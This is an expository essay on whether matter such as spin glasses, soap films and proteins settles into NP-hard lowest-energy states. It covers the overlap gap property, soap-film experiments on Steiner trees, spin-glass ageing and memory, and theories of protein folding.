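### Gaps between near-optimal states

Some random models seem to be hard even to approximate. One is a spin glass in which each coupling acts on a group of four spins:

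E = −Σ Jᵢⱼₖₗ sᵢsⱼsₖsₗ

Here the near-optimal configurations form separate clusters. Any two configurations within a small enough energy margin of the optimum are either very alike or very different. Researchers call this the overlap gap property. David Gamarnik's survey *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) traces its discovery to work on random satisfiability problems in the mid-2000s.

The overlap gap property stops an algorithm from finding near-optimal configurations if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. Suppose that no two near-optimal configurations have an overlap with absolute value between 0.3 and 0.7, even when they belong to different instances, one made from the other by replacing some of the couplings.

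We run the algorithm on one instance and keep its output. We then replace the couplings in small batches, rerunning the algorithm after each batch, until none of the original couplings remain. If every output is near-optimal, the overlap with the first output falls from 1 to near 0, because near-optimal configurations of two unrelated instances have almost nothing in common. If each batch changes the overlap by at most 0.1, some output must have an overlap between 0.3 and 0.7 with the first. No near-optimal configuration has an overlap in that range, so the algorithm fails on at least one of the instances.

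This argument needs no assumption such as P ≠ NP, but it does require the algorithm to be reliable. With 20 batches there are 21 runs, so an algorithm that fails on one instance in ten could fail in at least one of them, and then there would be no contradiction.

*Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) applied the method to spin glasses with interactions among larger groups of spins, both ordinary and continuous. It covers low-degree polynomials in the couplings, Boolean circuits with few layers, and Langevin dynamics, in which a system moves toward lower energy while heat perturbs it at random. Langevin dynamics matters most for the claim about matter because it is a standard model of how physical systems relax. The Langevin result applies to continuous spins over a time that does not grow with the size of the system.

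*The Overlap Gap Property: Separating Quantum and Quantum-Inspired Approximate Optimization Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar barrier for message-passing algorithms, the family that includes Montanari's, when spins interact in groups of four, six or any larger even number. The result depends on the gap extending to spins with intermediate values, which has not been proved.

Montanari's survey *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (2026) reports that no algorithm in a broad class of smooth algorithms can pass a certain energy threshold, which message passing can reach. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model this threshold is the optimum, because pairs of near-optimal configurations exist at every overlap.

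The property also appears where other known algorithms fail. In a large random network whose points have d lines on average, the largest independent set contains a fraction of about 2(log d)/d of the points when d is large. Despite decades of work, known efficient algorithms reliably find sets only up to half that size, and a form of the gap begins at that same halfway point.

### Easy problems that have the gap

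Such coincidences led many researchers to treat the gap as evidence that no efficient algorithm of any kind exists. The k-XOR problem was already a known counterexample. Each of its equations fixes the product of k spins at +1 or −1. When all the equations can hold at once, a solution is a ground state of a spin glass whose spins interact in groups of k. Random instances can have the gap, yet Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a solution quickly. Researchers mostly dismissed this case because of its special algebraic structure.

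*Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) gives a counterexample that is harder to dismiss, the problem of finding the shortest path between two points of a random network. Two near-shortest paths almost always either coincide or share hardly any lines. If they shared half their lines, the other halves would form a short loop near one of the endpoints, and these networks have few short loops. The gap argument therefore applies, and no smooth algorithm can find short paths with very high reliability. But standard textbook algorithms find the shortest path quickly and always succeed. They are not smooth, since adding one line can change the entire route.

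| Random problem | Gap? | What known fast algorithms achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model | No | Any fixed fraction of the optimum |
| Spin glass with groups of four | Yes | A threshold short of the optimum |
| Largest independent set | Yes, above half the maximum | About half the maximum |
| Solvable k-XOR equations | Yes | An exact solution |
| Shortest path | Yes | An exact solution |

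Li and Schramm also found a weakness in the argument against smooth algorithms. For shortest paths, the argument rules out polynomials of any fixed degree only if they are required to almost never fail. They constructed a polynomial that succeeds with probability approaching 1 and has a degree that grows slightly more slowly than log n.

Two months later, Huang and Sellke repaired part of this. If the gap is absent with probability f, their argument can, in suitable models, rule out polynomials of degree well below log(1/f), even those that succeed with only constant probability. For shortest paths, f shrinks so slowly that the argument covers only degrees below about log log n, and so does not rule out Li and Schramm's polynomial. In the spin glasses with a gap, f is exponentially small in n, so the argument can rule out polynomials of degree almost as large as n.

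The counterexamples therefore undermine the inference that a gap makes a problem hard for every algorithm, but the theorems about smooth algorithms still hold. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) draws the same distinction. A gap is only weak evidence that a problem is hard for a predictor that can use any method. It is better evidence that the problem is hard for a physical system, such as a cooling magnet. Physical relaxation resembles Langevin dynamics much more closely than Gaussian elimination, at least over times short enough for small changes in the couplings to have small effects.

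Equilibrium analysis is a poor guide to both. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) points out that an efficient algorithm need not sample the states that dominate equilibrium. Those states may be isolated from one another, while rare, dense clusters of good solutions remain easy to reach.

### What carries over to three dimensions

Real spin glasses are closer to the Edwards–Anderson model, in which random couplings join only neighbouring spins on a lattice. A simple argument shows that this model has no overlap gap of the kind described above.

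If a cube of side L, with no bond stronger than J, is in its ground state, reversing every spin to the left of a flat plane changes the contribution of only the L² bonds that cross the plane. The energy therefore rises by at most 2JL², or 2J/L per spin, which is 0.02J for L = 100. Moving the plane across the cube takes the overlap with the ground state from 1 to −1 in small steps. For any fixed energy margin per spin, a large enough cube therefore has near-optimal configurations at practically every overlap.

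This does not work in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where half of all bonds run between any two halves of the system. Reversing a randomly chosen half of the spins in its ground state raises the energy from −0.763 per spin to about zero.

The absence of a gap agrees with the block method of the previous section, which comes within any fixed margin on a cubic lattice. A real magnet may still not move easily between these states, because the waiting time at a barrier depends on the barrier's total height, not its height per spin. In the cube with L = 100, the reversal could require as much as 20,000J in total.

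The nature of the low-temperature phase in low dimensions is still under debate, according to *Large connectivity expansion of Ising Spin Glasses on random graphs* (2026). Physicists disagree about which states have a total energy very close to the minimum. On one view, a three-dimensional glass has many very different states of almost equal energy, as in Parisi's theory. On the rival view, it has essentially two, which differ by the reversal of every spin, and the energy needed to reverse a large region of either state grows with the region's size.

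The mathematical tools developed for the fully connected model do not transfer easily to other models. Mourrat notes in *Spin Glasses and the Parisi Formula* that the classical theory does not cover many interesting models, and that direct generalisations of Parisi's formula give wrong predictions for them.

Progress has come from simplified lattices. *Positive-temperature spin-glass order on the three-dimensional Migdal-Kadanoff lattice* (2026) proves that the spins of one such lattice freeze into a disordered pattern at low but non-zero temperatures. Physicists use this lattice, which is built by repeatedly replacing each bond with a small network of bonds, to approximate the cubic one. Neither this proof nor the results for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model determine how hard it is to find the exact ground state of a typical three-dimensional sample.

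## Laboratory tests of whether matter reaches its lowest energy

Experiments on soap films, magnets and proteins can show whether matter settles into its lowest-energy state. Two philosophers of computing thought that soap films do so even when that state is NP-hard to compute, and concluded that P = NP.

### The soap-film argument that P = NP

A Steiner tree is the shortest network of straight lines that connects a given set of points, where the lines may also meet at extra junctions between the points. Finding a Steiner tree is NP-hard. When pins held between two parallel glass plates are dipped in soapy water and lifted out, a film stretches between the pins. The film's energy is proportional to its length as seen through the glass, so its lowest-energy shape is a Steiner tree.

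Bringsjord and Taylor (2004), in *P=NP*, turned this classroom demonstration into a proof. Without its logical notation, it has four premises:

1. If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves the Steiner problem in polynomial time, then P = NP.
2. The soap film solves the problem in polynomial time. Building the apparatus takes a number of steps proportional to the number of pins, and dipping and withdrawing it takes two more.
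3. If an ordinary physical process solves the problem in polynomial time, a physical computer can do so too.
4. If a physical computer can do so, a Turing machine can.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first and last premises are hard to dispute. The third rests on "digital physics", the view that the universe is a kind of computer. Several people in a 2004 newsgroup thread, *paper claiming p=np and soap bubbles*, objected that nobody had shown that a Turing machine can simulate nature in polynomial time. The third premise is still plausible for something as simple as a soap film, and the weak point of the argument is the second premise.

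Bringsjord and Taylor argued by induction that the film always forms the shortest network. They found it hard to see how physical principles that produce the shortest network for n pins could fail to do so for n + 1. But surface tension only acts locally. For any number of pins, it pulls each piece of film straight and makes the pieces meet in threes, at angles of 120°. Many networks meet those conditions, and most of them are not the shortest.

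Four pins at the corners of a rectangle with sides 1 and 1.2 are enough to show this:

| Network | Length |
|---|---|
| Two junctions, joined by a line parallel to the long sides | 1.2 + √3 ≈ 2.93 |
| Two junctions, joined by a line parallel to the short sides | 1 + 1.2√3 ≈ 3.08 |
| One junction in the centre, where both diagonals cross | 3.12 |

The second network is 5% longer than the first, but moving its junctions slightly in any direction makes it longer. It can change into the first only by passing through the cross, which is longer than either. A film that forms the second network will therefore stay there unless something disturbs it.

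This objection was decades old. In September 1976, Cyril Isenberg described soap films as an analogue computer in *American Scientist*. A letter to the magazine replied that one can list all the local minima for a set of pins. Finding the shortest of them is the hard part, and that problem is NP-complete.

The soap-film argument can also be reversed. If P ≠ NP and a computer can simulate a system with at most a polynomial slowdown, then on some instances the system can't reach an NP-hard minimum in polynomial time. The argument doesn't identify which instances those are.

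Those who accept this argument usually add that matter instead settles in a kinetically accessible state, meaning one it can reach from its starting conditions in the time available. The argument doesn't imply this second claim, which needs separate evidence.

### Soap films between glass plates

In the newsgroup thread, Craig Feinstein offered to bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which soap films missed the global minimum. Aaronson couldn't find one, so he did the experiment himself. He bought two 8-by-9-inch glass plates, cut thin copper rods into one-inch pegs and attached them to the plates with suction cups. He took the peg arrangements, mostly of 3 to 7 pegs, from an online library of test problems.

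With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network, but it failed more often with more pegs. Dipping the same arrangement of pegs twice could produce two different networks. Some films left a peg unconnected. Others contained a closed triangle, which a shortest network never contains, because removing one side would shorten it and leave everything connected. Sometimes a film started as a poor network and slowly relaxed into a better one, which could take about ten seconds even with four or five pegs.

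This was one informal experiment. Aaronson gave no counts, and he wrote in his first report in the thread that he did no statistical analysis. He also acknowledged that misplaced pegs or his own hands might have affected some results. He used at most seven pegs, too few to show how the time would grow with more. There are only 945 ways to link seven pegs through five junctions, which a computer can check in a moment, compared with about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to link twenty pegs through eighteen. But one clear case of a film forming a longer network is enough to refute the claim that films always form the shortest one.

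Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008), in *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*, controlled the conditions more closely. They placed six pins one inch apart at the corners of a regular hexagon and compared four pin widths. The shortest network runs along five sides of the hexagon and is 5 inches long. With 0.32 mm pins, they saw this network and two others, about 5.20 and 5.29 inches long. With 0.80 mm pins, the most common film was 1 + √19, or about 5.36, inches long, which is 7% above the minimum. With much thicker pins, they began to see networks without any extra junctions.

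The result also depended on how they withdrew the plates, and withdrawing them the same way usually gave the same network. They never saw closed loops when they drew the plates gently out of a solution without bubbles, so the triangles in Aaronson's experiment may have come from bubbles or rough handling.

The films missed the shortest network for a regular hexagon, which is easy to work out with pencil and paper, so a miss is not evidence that an instance is hard. The effect of pin width also shows that a real film only approximates the mathematical problem. With many pins, the lengths of competing networks may differ by less than the width of a pin.

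Stephen Wolfram takes a similar view of matter in general in *A New Kind of Science*. He notes that finding the minimum is NP-complete in standard models of proteins and spin glasses, but thinks that true minima are probably very rare in nature and that what we see is usually just the result of some process. He illustrates this by building a cluster of circles one at a time, placing each as close to the centre as possible. Equal circles form a simple repeating pattern, while circles of very different sizes form a complicated one that may have little to do with the densest packing. Wolfram is generalising from examples, and his argument doesn't depend on NP-hardness. The circles can miss the densest packing simply because the earlier ones never move.

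### Magnets that keep ageing

Spin glasses provide much better data, because physicists have measured them carefully for half a century. They often study copper containing a few per cent of manganese. As the distance between two manganese atoms grows, their coupling alternates between favouring aligned spins and favouring opposite spins, so atoms at random positions have couplings of both signs. Below what is called the glass temperature, the spins freeze into a disordered pattern.

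In a typical experiment, physicists cool the sample below its glass temperature in a weak magnetic field, hold it there for some time, switch off the field and record how the remaining magnetisation decays. In a spin glass, the magnetisation decays more slowly after a longer wait, an effect called ageing. The length of the wait would make no difference if the sample were in equilibrium. On a logarithmic time scale, the decay is usually fastest at a time roughly equal to the wait, so after an hour's wait it is fastest about an hour after the field is switched off.

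Before 1984, many physicists believed that a spin glass cooled in a field was in equilibrium, because its magnetisation hardly changed while the field stayed on. Chamberlin and colleagues disproved this by showing that the decay after the field was switched off depended on how long the sample had spent in the field (Dahlberg, González-Adalid Pemartín et al., 2024, *Spin-glass dynamics*). A steady measurement therefore does not prove that a material has reached equilibrium.

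In *Experimental Determination of the Critical Spin Glass Correlation Length*, Kenning, Schlagel and Thompson (2020) measured ageing in a copper-manganese crystal close to its glass temperature, with waits from 100 to 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). *Canonical spin glass behavior and memory effects in van der Waals magnet* (2026) reports ageing in a very different material, a layered compound of iron, nickel, gallium and tellurium.

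Energy barriers explain why waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. The typical time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so the highest barrier B that a sample can cross grows only with the logarithm of the time t:

B = kT ln(t/τ)

Here τ is the time for a single attempt, about 2 × 10⁻¹³ seconds in these alloys.

| Time available | Highest barrier crossed |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 34 kT |
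| 100,000 seconds | 41 kT |
| Age of the universe | 70 kT |

*On the superposition principle and non-linear response in spin glasses* (2022) concludes that a spin glass can't reach true equilibrium on laboratory time scales, except perhaps very close to its glass temperature. According to Dahlberg and colleagues, no experiment has reached equilibrium yet. Simulations have reached it for cubes of 32³ spins at 0.64 times the glass temperature, but they used an algorithm that swaps configurations between copies at different temperatures, which a real magnet can't do.

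### How far the order spreads

As a spin glass ages, regions form in which the spins have settled into a common low-energy pattern. The pattern looks random, so ordinary X-ray or neutron measurements can't reveal the size of these regions. Physicists infer it from the effect of a magnetic field, which lowers the barriers by an amount that depends on the number N of spins that move together:

kT ln(t/τ) = B − NχH²

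Here t is the time at which the response peaks, H is the field and χ is the magnetic susceptibility per spin. Plotting ln t against H² for experiments in different fields gives a straight line whose slope gives N. The size of the regions, called the correlation length, is slightly more than the cube root of N, in units of the average spacing between magnetic atoms.

In the late 1990s, the largest measured correlation length was about 50 spacings. Most samples were made of tiny crystal grains, which stopped the order from spreading. In large single crystals, the correlation length later reached 234 spacings. *On the Slowing Down of Spin Glass Correlation Length Growth* (Zhai, Martin-Mayor and colleagues, 2020) gives this record length as about 150 nanometres. A crystal one millimetre across could hold about 300 billion regions of that size.

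The growth is also extremely slow. In thin copper-manganese films, the correlation length grows with time t roughly as t^(1/z), where z is about 9.6 times the glass temperature divided by the temperature of the sample. At nine-tenths of the glass temperature, the elapsed time must increase about 1,650-fold for the length to double, so the length reached after one hour would double in ten weeks and double again in about 300 years. Zhai and colleagues found that growth in single crystals slows further as the regions get larger.

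### Rejuvenation and memory

A 1998 experiment by Jonason and colleagues suggests that slow cooling does less than expected to bring a magnet close to its ground state. They used an insulating spin glass, CdCr1.7In0.3S4, with a glass temperature of 16.7 K. They applied a weak oscillating field and recorded the part of the magnetic response that lags behind it. This part shrinks as the sample ages.

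Physicists cooling a spin glass paused at 12 K for 7 hours, and its magnetic response fell. When they resumed cooling, the response soon returned to the values for a sample cooled without a pause, an effect called rejuvenation. When they warmed the sample again, the response dipped near 12 K, just as it had during the pause, which is called the memory effect. *Spin Glasses* (2025) describes a version with two pauses, 7 hours at 12 K and 40 hours at 9 K, in which both dips reappeared on warming.

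Paga, He and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying memory in spin glasses*, measured both effects as correlation lengths in a copper-manganese crystal with a glass temperature of 41.6 K:

| Treatment before the measurement | Measured at | Correlation length in spacings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours at 26 K | 26 K | 11.96 |
| 1 hour at 30 K, then 3 hours at 26 K | 26 K | 11.79 |
| 1 hour at 30 K | 30 K | 13.08 |
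| 1 hour at 30 K, 10 minutes at 26 K, back to 30 K | 30 K | 12.62 |
| 1 hour at 30 K, 3 hours at 26 K, back to 30 K | 30 K | 12.24 |
| 1 hour at 30 K, 3 hours at 16 K, back to 30 K | 30 K | 12.85 |

The first two rows show rejuvenation: an hour at 30 K did not advance the sample's ordering at 26 K. The other rows show memory, since most of the order from the first hour survived the colder period. Three hours at 26 K destroyed more of that order than 10 minutes did. At 16 K the spins moved so little that 3 hours did less damage than 10 minutes at 26 K.

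The usual explanation is temperature chaos, which means that the equilibrium patterns at two nearby temperatures can be almost unrelated over long distances. When the sample cools, the old pattern freezes and a new one starts to grow, only partly disturbing the old one. Dahlberg and colleagues describe an experiment that found the threshold temperature drop in a crystal held at 18 K for 10,000 seconds. Ageing continued as if the sample had waited a little longer after a temporary drop of 0.45 K, but not after one of 0.46 K.

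So spin glasses remain far from equilibrium, but the earlier calculation for blocks suggests that their energy may be only slightly above the minimum. If a cubic lattice with bonds of strength at most J between neighbours were divided into blocks 234 spins wide, each in its own lowest-energy state, the total energy would be at most about 0.026J per spin above the minimum, however badly the blocks fitted together. A magnet's energy can therefore be close to the minimum even when most of its spins are arranged differently from the ground state.

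Ageing also doesn't show that NP-hardness keeps the magnet from reaching its lowest energy. Polymers, gelatin gels and ordinary glasses age too, and the quantum annealer described in an earlier section got stuck on instances that maximum-flow algorithms solve in polynomial time. Slow relaxation shows that energy barriers are high compared with kT, which can be true whether or not some algorithm could find the minimum quickly.

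### Ribonuclease and the thermodynamic hypothesis

Proteins seem to behave in the opposite way. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and colleagues studied ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids that cuts RNA. Four bonds between pairs of sulphur atoms hold its chain in shape. These eight sulphur atoms can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, but only one occurs in the working enzyme.

Anfinsen's group unfolded the protein with urea and broke the four bonds with a second chemical, and the enzyme stopped working. When the group removed both chemicals and exposed the solution to air, nearly all the activity returned, which meant the chain had folded correctly and the right sulphur atoms had paired up.

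In another experiment, they let the bonds form while urea still kept the chain unfolded. The atoms paired up more or less at random, and the product had only about 1% of the normal activity, as expected if one pairing in 105 is correct. Removing the urea didn't repair these scrambled molecules, because the wrong bonds held them in place. But adding a trace of the bond-breaking chemical let the bonds rearrange, and the molecules returned to their native state within hours.

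The chain thus reached the same state from two very different starting points, whereas the state of a spin glass depends on its history. The natural explanation is that the native state has the lowest free energy of all the states the chain can reach. Anfinsen generalised this explanation into the thermodynamic hypothesis. Many other small proteins also unfold and refold reversibly.

The scrambled ribonuclease molecules had essentially the same native state available with or without the trace of chemical, but they reached it only when their bonds could rearrange. Refolding experiments can compare only the states that molecules visit, so ribonuclease would have refolded in the same way even if a state of still lower free energy lay behind a high enough barrier.

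### Proteins that work above their minimum

For some proteins, such a lower state exists. Alpha-lytic protease is a bacterial enzyme of 198 amino acids that digests other proteins. Bacteria make it with an extra segment of 166 amino acids that helps it fold, and the finished enzyme then destroys this segment. David Agard and colleagues found that without the segment the chain stays in a loose, inactive form. From their measurements, they estimated that it would take about 1,800 years for half the molecules to fold unaided, and about 1.2 years for half the folded ones to unfold.

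At equilibrium, as many molecules fold as unfold each second, so these two times imply about 1,800/1.2 = 1,500 unfolded molecules for every folded one. The native state's free energy is therefore higher than the unfolded state's by kT ln 1,500, or about 7.3 kT. Even a perfect method for minimising free energy would predict the wrong shape for this enzyme, which works only because a high barrier to unfolding keeps it folded.

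Serpins, a family of proteins that block protein-cutting enzymes, depend on being in a higher-energy state. A working serpin has an exposed loop that attracts its target enzyme. When the enzyme cuts the loop, the loop inserts into the body of the serpin and drags the enzyme about 7 nanometres to the other end, which deforms the enzyme's active site. The released free energy drives this motion. A serpin with a cut loop is arguably a different molecule, but one member of the family, plasminogen activator inhibitor-1, inserts its loop without any cut. The same chain changes from its working shape to a more stable, inactive one, and the working shape has a half-life of an hour or two at body temperature.

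The prion protein can also take more than one form. Its normal form consists largely of spirals. The form that causes prion diseases has the same amino-acid sequence but contains many flat sheets, and it joins with other copies into clumps that can convert normal molecules to the disease-causing form. In 2001, Ilia Baskakov and colleagues found that, for mouse prion protein made in the laboratory, a sheet-rich form of several joined molecules was more stable than the normal single molecule. A large energy barrier separates the two, and they concluded that the protein folds into its normal shape because it can get there faster. Wolfram cites prions and chaperones, which are molecules that help proteins fold, as evidence that the way a protein assembles can affect its final shape.

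### Amyloid and the effect of concentration

Many proteins can form amyloid, long fibres in which copies of a chain stack into continuous sheets. Amyloid deposits occur in Alzheimer's disease and several other conditions. Whether amyloid or the native state has the lower free energy depends on the protein's concentration. Higher concentrations favour amyloid, because a molecule that joins a fibre loses its freedom to move through the solution, and it has less of this freedom to lose when the protein is concentrated.

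Suppose that joining a fibre lowers a molecule's free energy by 15 kT when the concentration is 1 mole per litre. At concentration c, in moles per litre, the change is

ΔF = −15 kT − kT ln c

This is zero at c = e⁻¹⁵, or about 0.3 micromoles per litre. Amyloid is more stable than the separate native molecules above that concentration and less stable below it.

In 2011, Andrew Baldwin and colleagues measured the stability of amyloid fibres from a series of proteins. They concluded that amyloid is probably the most stable form these molecules can take, even under the conditions in living organisms. On this view, many native proteins persist because high energy barriers keep them from forming fibres during the life of the cell.

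This is consistent with Anfinsen's results, because a dilute solution of ribonuclease can refold to the lowest state available to single chains, although a lower state may exist for many chains together. It also doesn't show that a protein has missed the minimum defined in the hardness proofs, because those proofs concern the lowest-energy fold of a single chain and amyloid contains many chains.

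### What these observations imply for P versus NP

Ribonuclease reaching its minimum energy and a spin glass failing to reach its minimum are both consistent with either P = NP or P ≠ NP. Natural proteins could all be easy instances of the folding problem, so ribonuclease could reach its minimum even if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm for finding a spin glass's minimum would exist, but the physical dynamics of a magnet might not implement it.

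To challenge P ≠ NP experimentally, researchers would have to build increasingly large instances of an NP-hard problem and show that the system reaches the minimum on even the hardest of them, in time that grows only polynomially with size. They would also need a polynomial-time simulation of the system, since otherwise the result might only mean that matter can solve problems in polynomial time that a Turing machine can't.

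An experimenter can encode a 3-SAT formula in a network of spins. If the spins settle at the target energy, their directions give a solution that is easy to check. If they settle at a higher energy, either the formula has no solution or the spins got stuck, and the experimenter can't tell which from the experiment alone.

Running times on small instances are a poor guide to how running time grows with instance size. Aaronson gives the example of a quantum algorithm that seemed to take polynomial time on random instances with up to about 20 variables. Other researchers then constructed instances on which a standard version of the algorithm provably takes exponential time.

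The known hardness proof for the two-dimensional HP model requires chains too long to make, so no one could use it to run such a test on proteins. Spins are more practical, because a 3-SAT clause needs only a few of them and engineers already build devices with programmable couplings.

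## Simulations of folding and why natural proteins find their shape

Anfinsen's experiments showed that ribonuclease finds its native state unaided, but not how it finds that state among so many alternatives. If each of the 100 links in a chain of about 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, conformations. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, calculated that trying them all at 10¹³ per second would take about 10²⁷ years.

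The paradox is named after the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal, who gave even more extreme numbers. In a talk recorded as *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), he estimated that a protein of 150 amino acids has 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations but has time to try at most about 10⁸ before it folds. He concluded that short stretches of the chain settle first and guide the rest, and that the final shape need not have the lowest free energy. Dill and Chan (1997) observe that this framed the puzzle as a choice between reaching the global energy minimum and folding quickly, as if a protein could not do both.

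### How a small bias shortens the search

The count becomes a folding time only if the chain is equally likely to try every conformation. Zwanzig and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model, each link is either correct or in one of two incorrect positions, and an incorrect position costs an extra energy U. Links change independently of one another. An incorrect link becomes correct at a rate r, which they set at 10⁹ per second, and a correct one becomes incorrect at the rate Kr, where K = 2e^(−U/kT). The average time until all N links are correct at once is approximately

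(1 + K)ᴺ / (NKr)

For 100 links, this gives:

| Energy penalty U | Links correct on average | Average time to reach the native shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8 × 10²⁸ years |
| 1 kT | 58% | 400,000 years |
| 2 kT | 79% | 1 second |
| 3 kT | 91% | 1.5 microseconds |

A penalty of 2 kT is small by molecular standards, but it shortens the search by a factor of more than 10³⁶. The exact rate r hardly matters, because a rate ten times slower makes each search time only ten times longer.

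The model covers only the search for the native shape. With a penalty of 2 kT, about 21 of the 100 links are wrong at a typical moment, and the chain leaves its native shape within about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds of finding it. A real protein needs further interactions to hold its native shape.

### Why this does not answer the hardness proofs

Levinthal's paradox is different from NP-hardness, though people often confuse the two. Levinthal's count of possible conformations shows only that blind search is slow, which, as Ngo and Marks warned, can be true of easy problems too. Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues, in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, point out that the same argument would prove that crystals can never form. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, is an example of the confusion, because he describes the hardness proofs as showing that Levinthal's random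 search is NP-hard.

The ground state of Zwanzig's chain is easy to compute because each link has a best position regardless of the others. A program can choose the 100 positions one at a time. Karplus notes that folding would not be NP-hard if each amino acid could settle independently, or if only near neighbours along the chain interacted. If each amino acid interacted only with the next, the layer method would need to store the state of just one amino acid at a time. With three states per amino acid, it would find the ground state of a 100-amino-acid chain in about 900 comparisons.

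The hardness proofs rely on contacts between distant parts of the chain, which make the best position for one amino acid depend on where many others are. Zwanzig's model leaves out these contacts. Like Unger and Moult, Bryngelson and colleagues note that the proofs do not show whether natural proteins fail to reach their energy minimum or belong to a subset of sequences that can reach it.

### The folding temperature and the glass temperature

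Conflicts between distant contacts make a protein resemble a spin glass. Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987) built a theory of folding on this resemblance in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*. They used Bernard Derrida's random energy model, which gives every configuration of a spin glass an energy drawn independently from a bell curve. They thought this assumption was reasonable for misfolded proteins because changing the state of one amino acid brings very different parts of the chain together.

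If all the energies were random, a protein would fold no better than any other chain. Bryngelson and Wolynes therefore added the assumption that contacts in the native state lower the energy by more than other contacts do on average. They called this the principle of minimal frustration.

Suppose the chain has e^(S₀/k) compact misfolded conformations, whose energies have an average of zero and a standard deviation of Δ. The native state has energy −G. As a misfolded chain cools, it occupies lower and rarer energies, so its entropy falls:

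S = S₀ − Δ²/(2kT²)

The entropy reaches zero at the glass temperature,

Tg = Δ/√(2kS₀)

Below this temperature, the chain is stuck in one of its few lowest-energy misfolded states. In a solution of identical chains, each molecule would have a definite wrong shape, but the shape would vary from molecule to molecule.

The folding temperature Tf is the temperature at which the native state and the misfolded states have equal free energy. The misfolded states have free energy −Δ²/(2kT) − TS₀, so Tf satisfies

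G = TfS₀ + Δ²/(2kTf)

Above the folding temperature Tf, the native state is unstable, and below the glass transition temperature Tg, the chain moves too slowly to find it. A chain can therefore fold reliably only between the two temperatures, which requires Tf/Tg to be greater than 1.

Bryngelson and colleagues estimate that a compact chain has about 1.5 conformations per amino acid, so a protein of 60 amino acids has about 1.5⁶⁰, or 37 billion. If Δ is 5.6 kT and G is 42 kT, with kT measured at 300 K, the glass temperature is 241 K and the folding temperature is 354 K. The ratio of folding to glass temperature is 1.47, so the protein can fold at room temperature. The lowest of the 37 billion misfolded states has an energy of about −39 kT, only 3 kT above the native state. If the native state were also at −39 kT, the folding temperature would drop to the glass temperature, about 241 K, and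 the chain could not fold at any temperature.

At the glass temperature, the chain has to do a search like the one Levinthal described. Escaping from a deep trap takes about as many steps as there are compact conformations, because the chain has to find a rare exit with almost no barrier.

Between the two temperatures, the energy falls on average as the chain gains native contacts, even though many individual moves raise it. This is the theory behind the folding funnel, whose walls are rough because of the random contacts. Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai (1995) emphasise that a chain can descend the funnel by many routes, so it does not need the single pathway that Levinthal proposed.

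### Testing the ratio

Socci and Onuchic tested the theory on chains of 27 beads on a cubic grid, which are small enough to simulate many times. The chains had two kinds of bead. A contact between beads of the same kind had energy −3, and one between different kinds had energy −1. The most compact shape is a 3 × 3 × 3 cube with 28 contacts, so no fold can have an energy below −84. Bryngelson and colleagues report results for six sequences, including these four:

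| Sequence | Lowest energy | Tf | Tg | Tf/Tg | Shortest folding time, in millions of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 002 | −84 | 1.285 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 20 |
| 004 | −84 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 16 |
| 005 | −82 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 23 |
| 013 | −76 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 97 |

The folding times were measured at the temperature at which each chain folded fastest. Even sequence 013 found its lowest-energy shape, but only at temperatures too high for that shape to be stable. Socci and Onuchic defined Tg as the temperature at which folding took about half a billion steps. At temperatures low enough for sequence 013 to stay folded, it took longer than that to fold. Tg depends on the chosen limit, but changing the limit by a factor of eight changed Tg by only 10%.

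Sequences 004 and 005 differ by a single bead. That mutation removed the last unfavourable contacts from the ground state and raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.31.

The ratio is difficult to measure in real proteins. *Theory of Protein Folding* (Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes, 1997) cites data on a dense, slightly wet form of legumin, a seed protein. It unfolded at about 410 K when heated. The unfolded material could not refold and became a glass when cooled to 320 K. This gives a ratio of 1.3, which Onuchic and colleagues think is probably too low for single molecules surrounded by water.

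### Two hundred random chains

Socci and Onuchic's two best sequences had perfect ground states, with no unfavourable contacts. To test how often chains with random interactions fold, Sali, Shakhnovich and Karplus (1994), in *Kinetics of protein folding*, generated 200 random chains of 27 beads, giving each pair of beads its own random contact energy. A chain can fill the 3 × 3 × 3 cube in 103,346 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, so they could list them all by computer and find each chain's lowest-energy compact shape. They then simulated each chain's random movements to see whether it would reach that shape.

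At least 30 of the 200 simulated chains folded, according to Karplus, in about 5 × 10⁷ steps, though each chain has about 10¹⁶ possible conformations. *How does a protein fold?* (1994), a companion paper by the same three researchers, explains why so few steps were enough. The chain first collapses into a loose ball, which leaves only about 10¹⁰ conformations to search. About 1,000 of these are transition states, from which the chain folds rapidly. On average, the chain should therefore find a transition state after trying roughly 10⁷ conformations, which is close to the number of steps in the simulations.

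Sali and colleagues compared the chains that folded with those that did not. Several features that other researchers had proposed as necessary turned out not to be:

- a high proportion of contacts between beads close together along the chain
- a large amount of regular local structure, such as helices
- a strong match between the native contacts and the most attractive pairs of beads
- many low-energy states that resemble the native one

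The successful chains differed from the rest in having a native state with much lower energy than their other compact shapes. Such a state remains stable at temperatures high enough for the chain to move freely, as in Bryngelson and Wolynes's theory.

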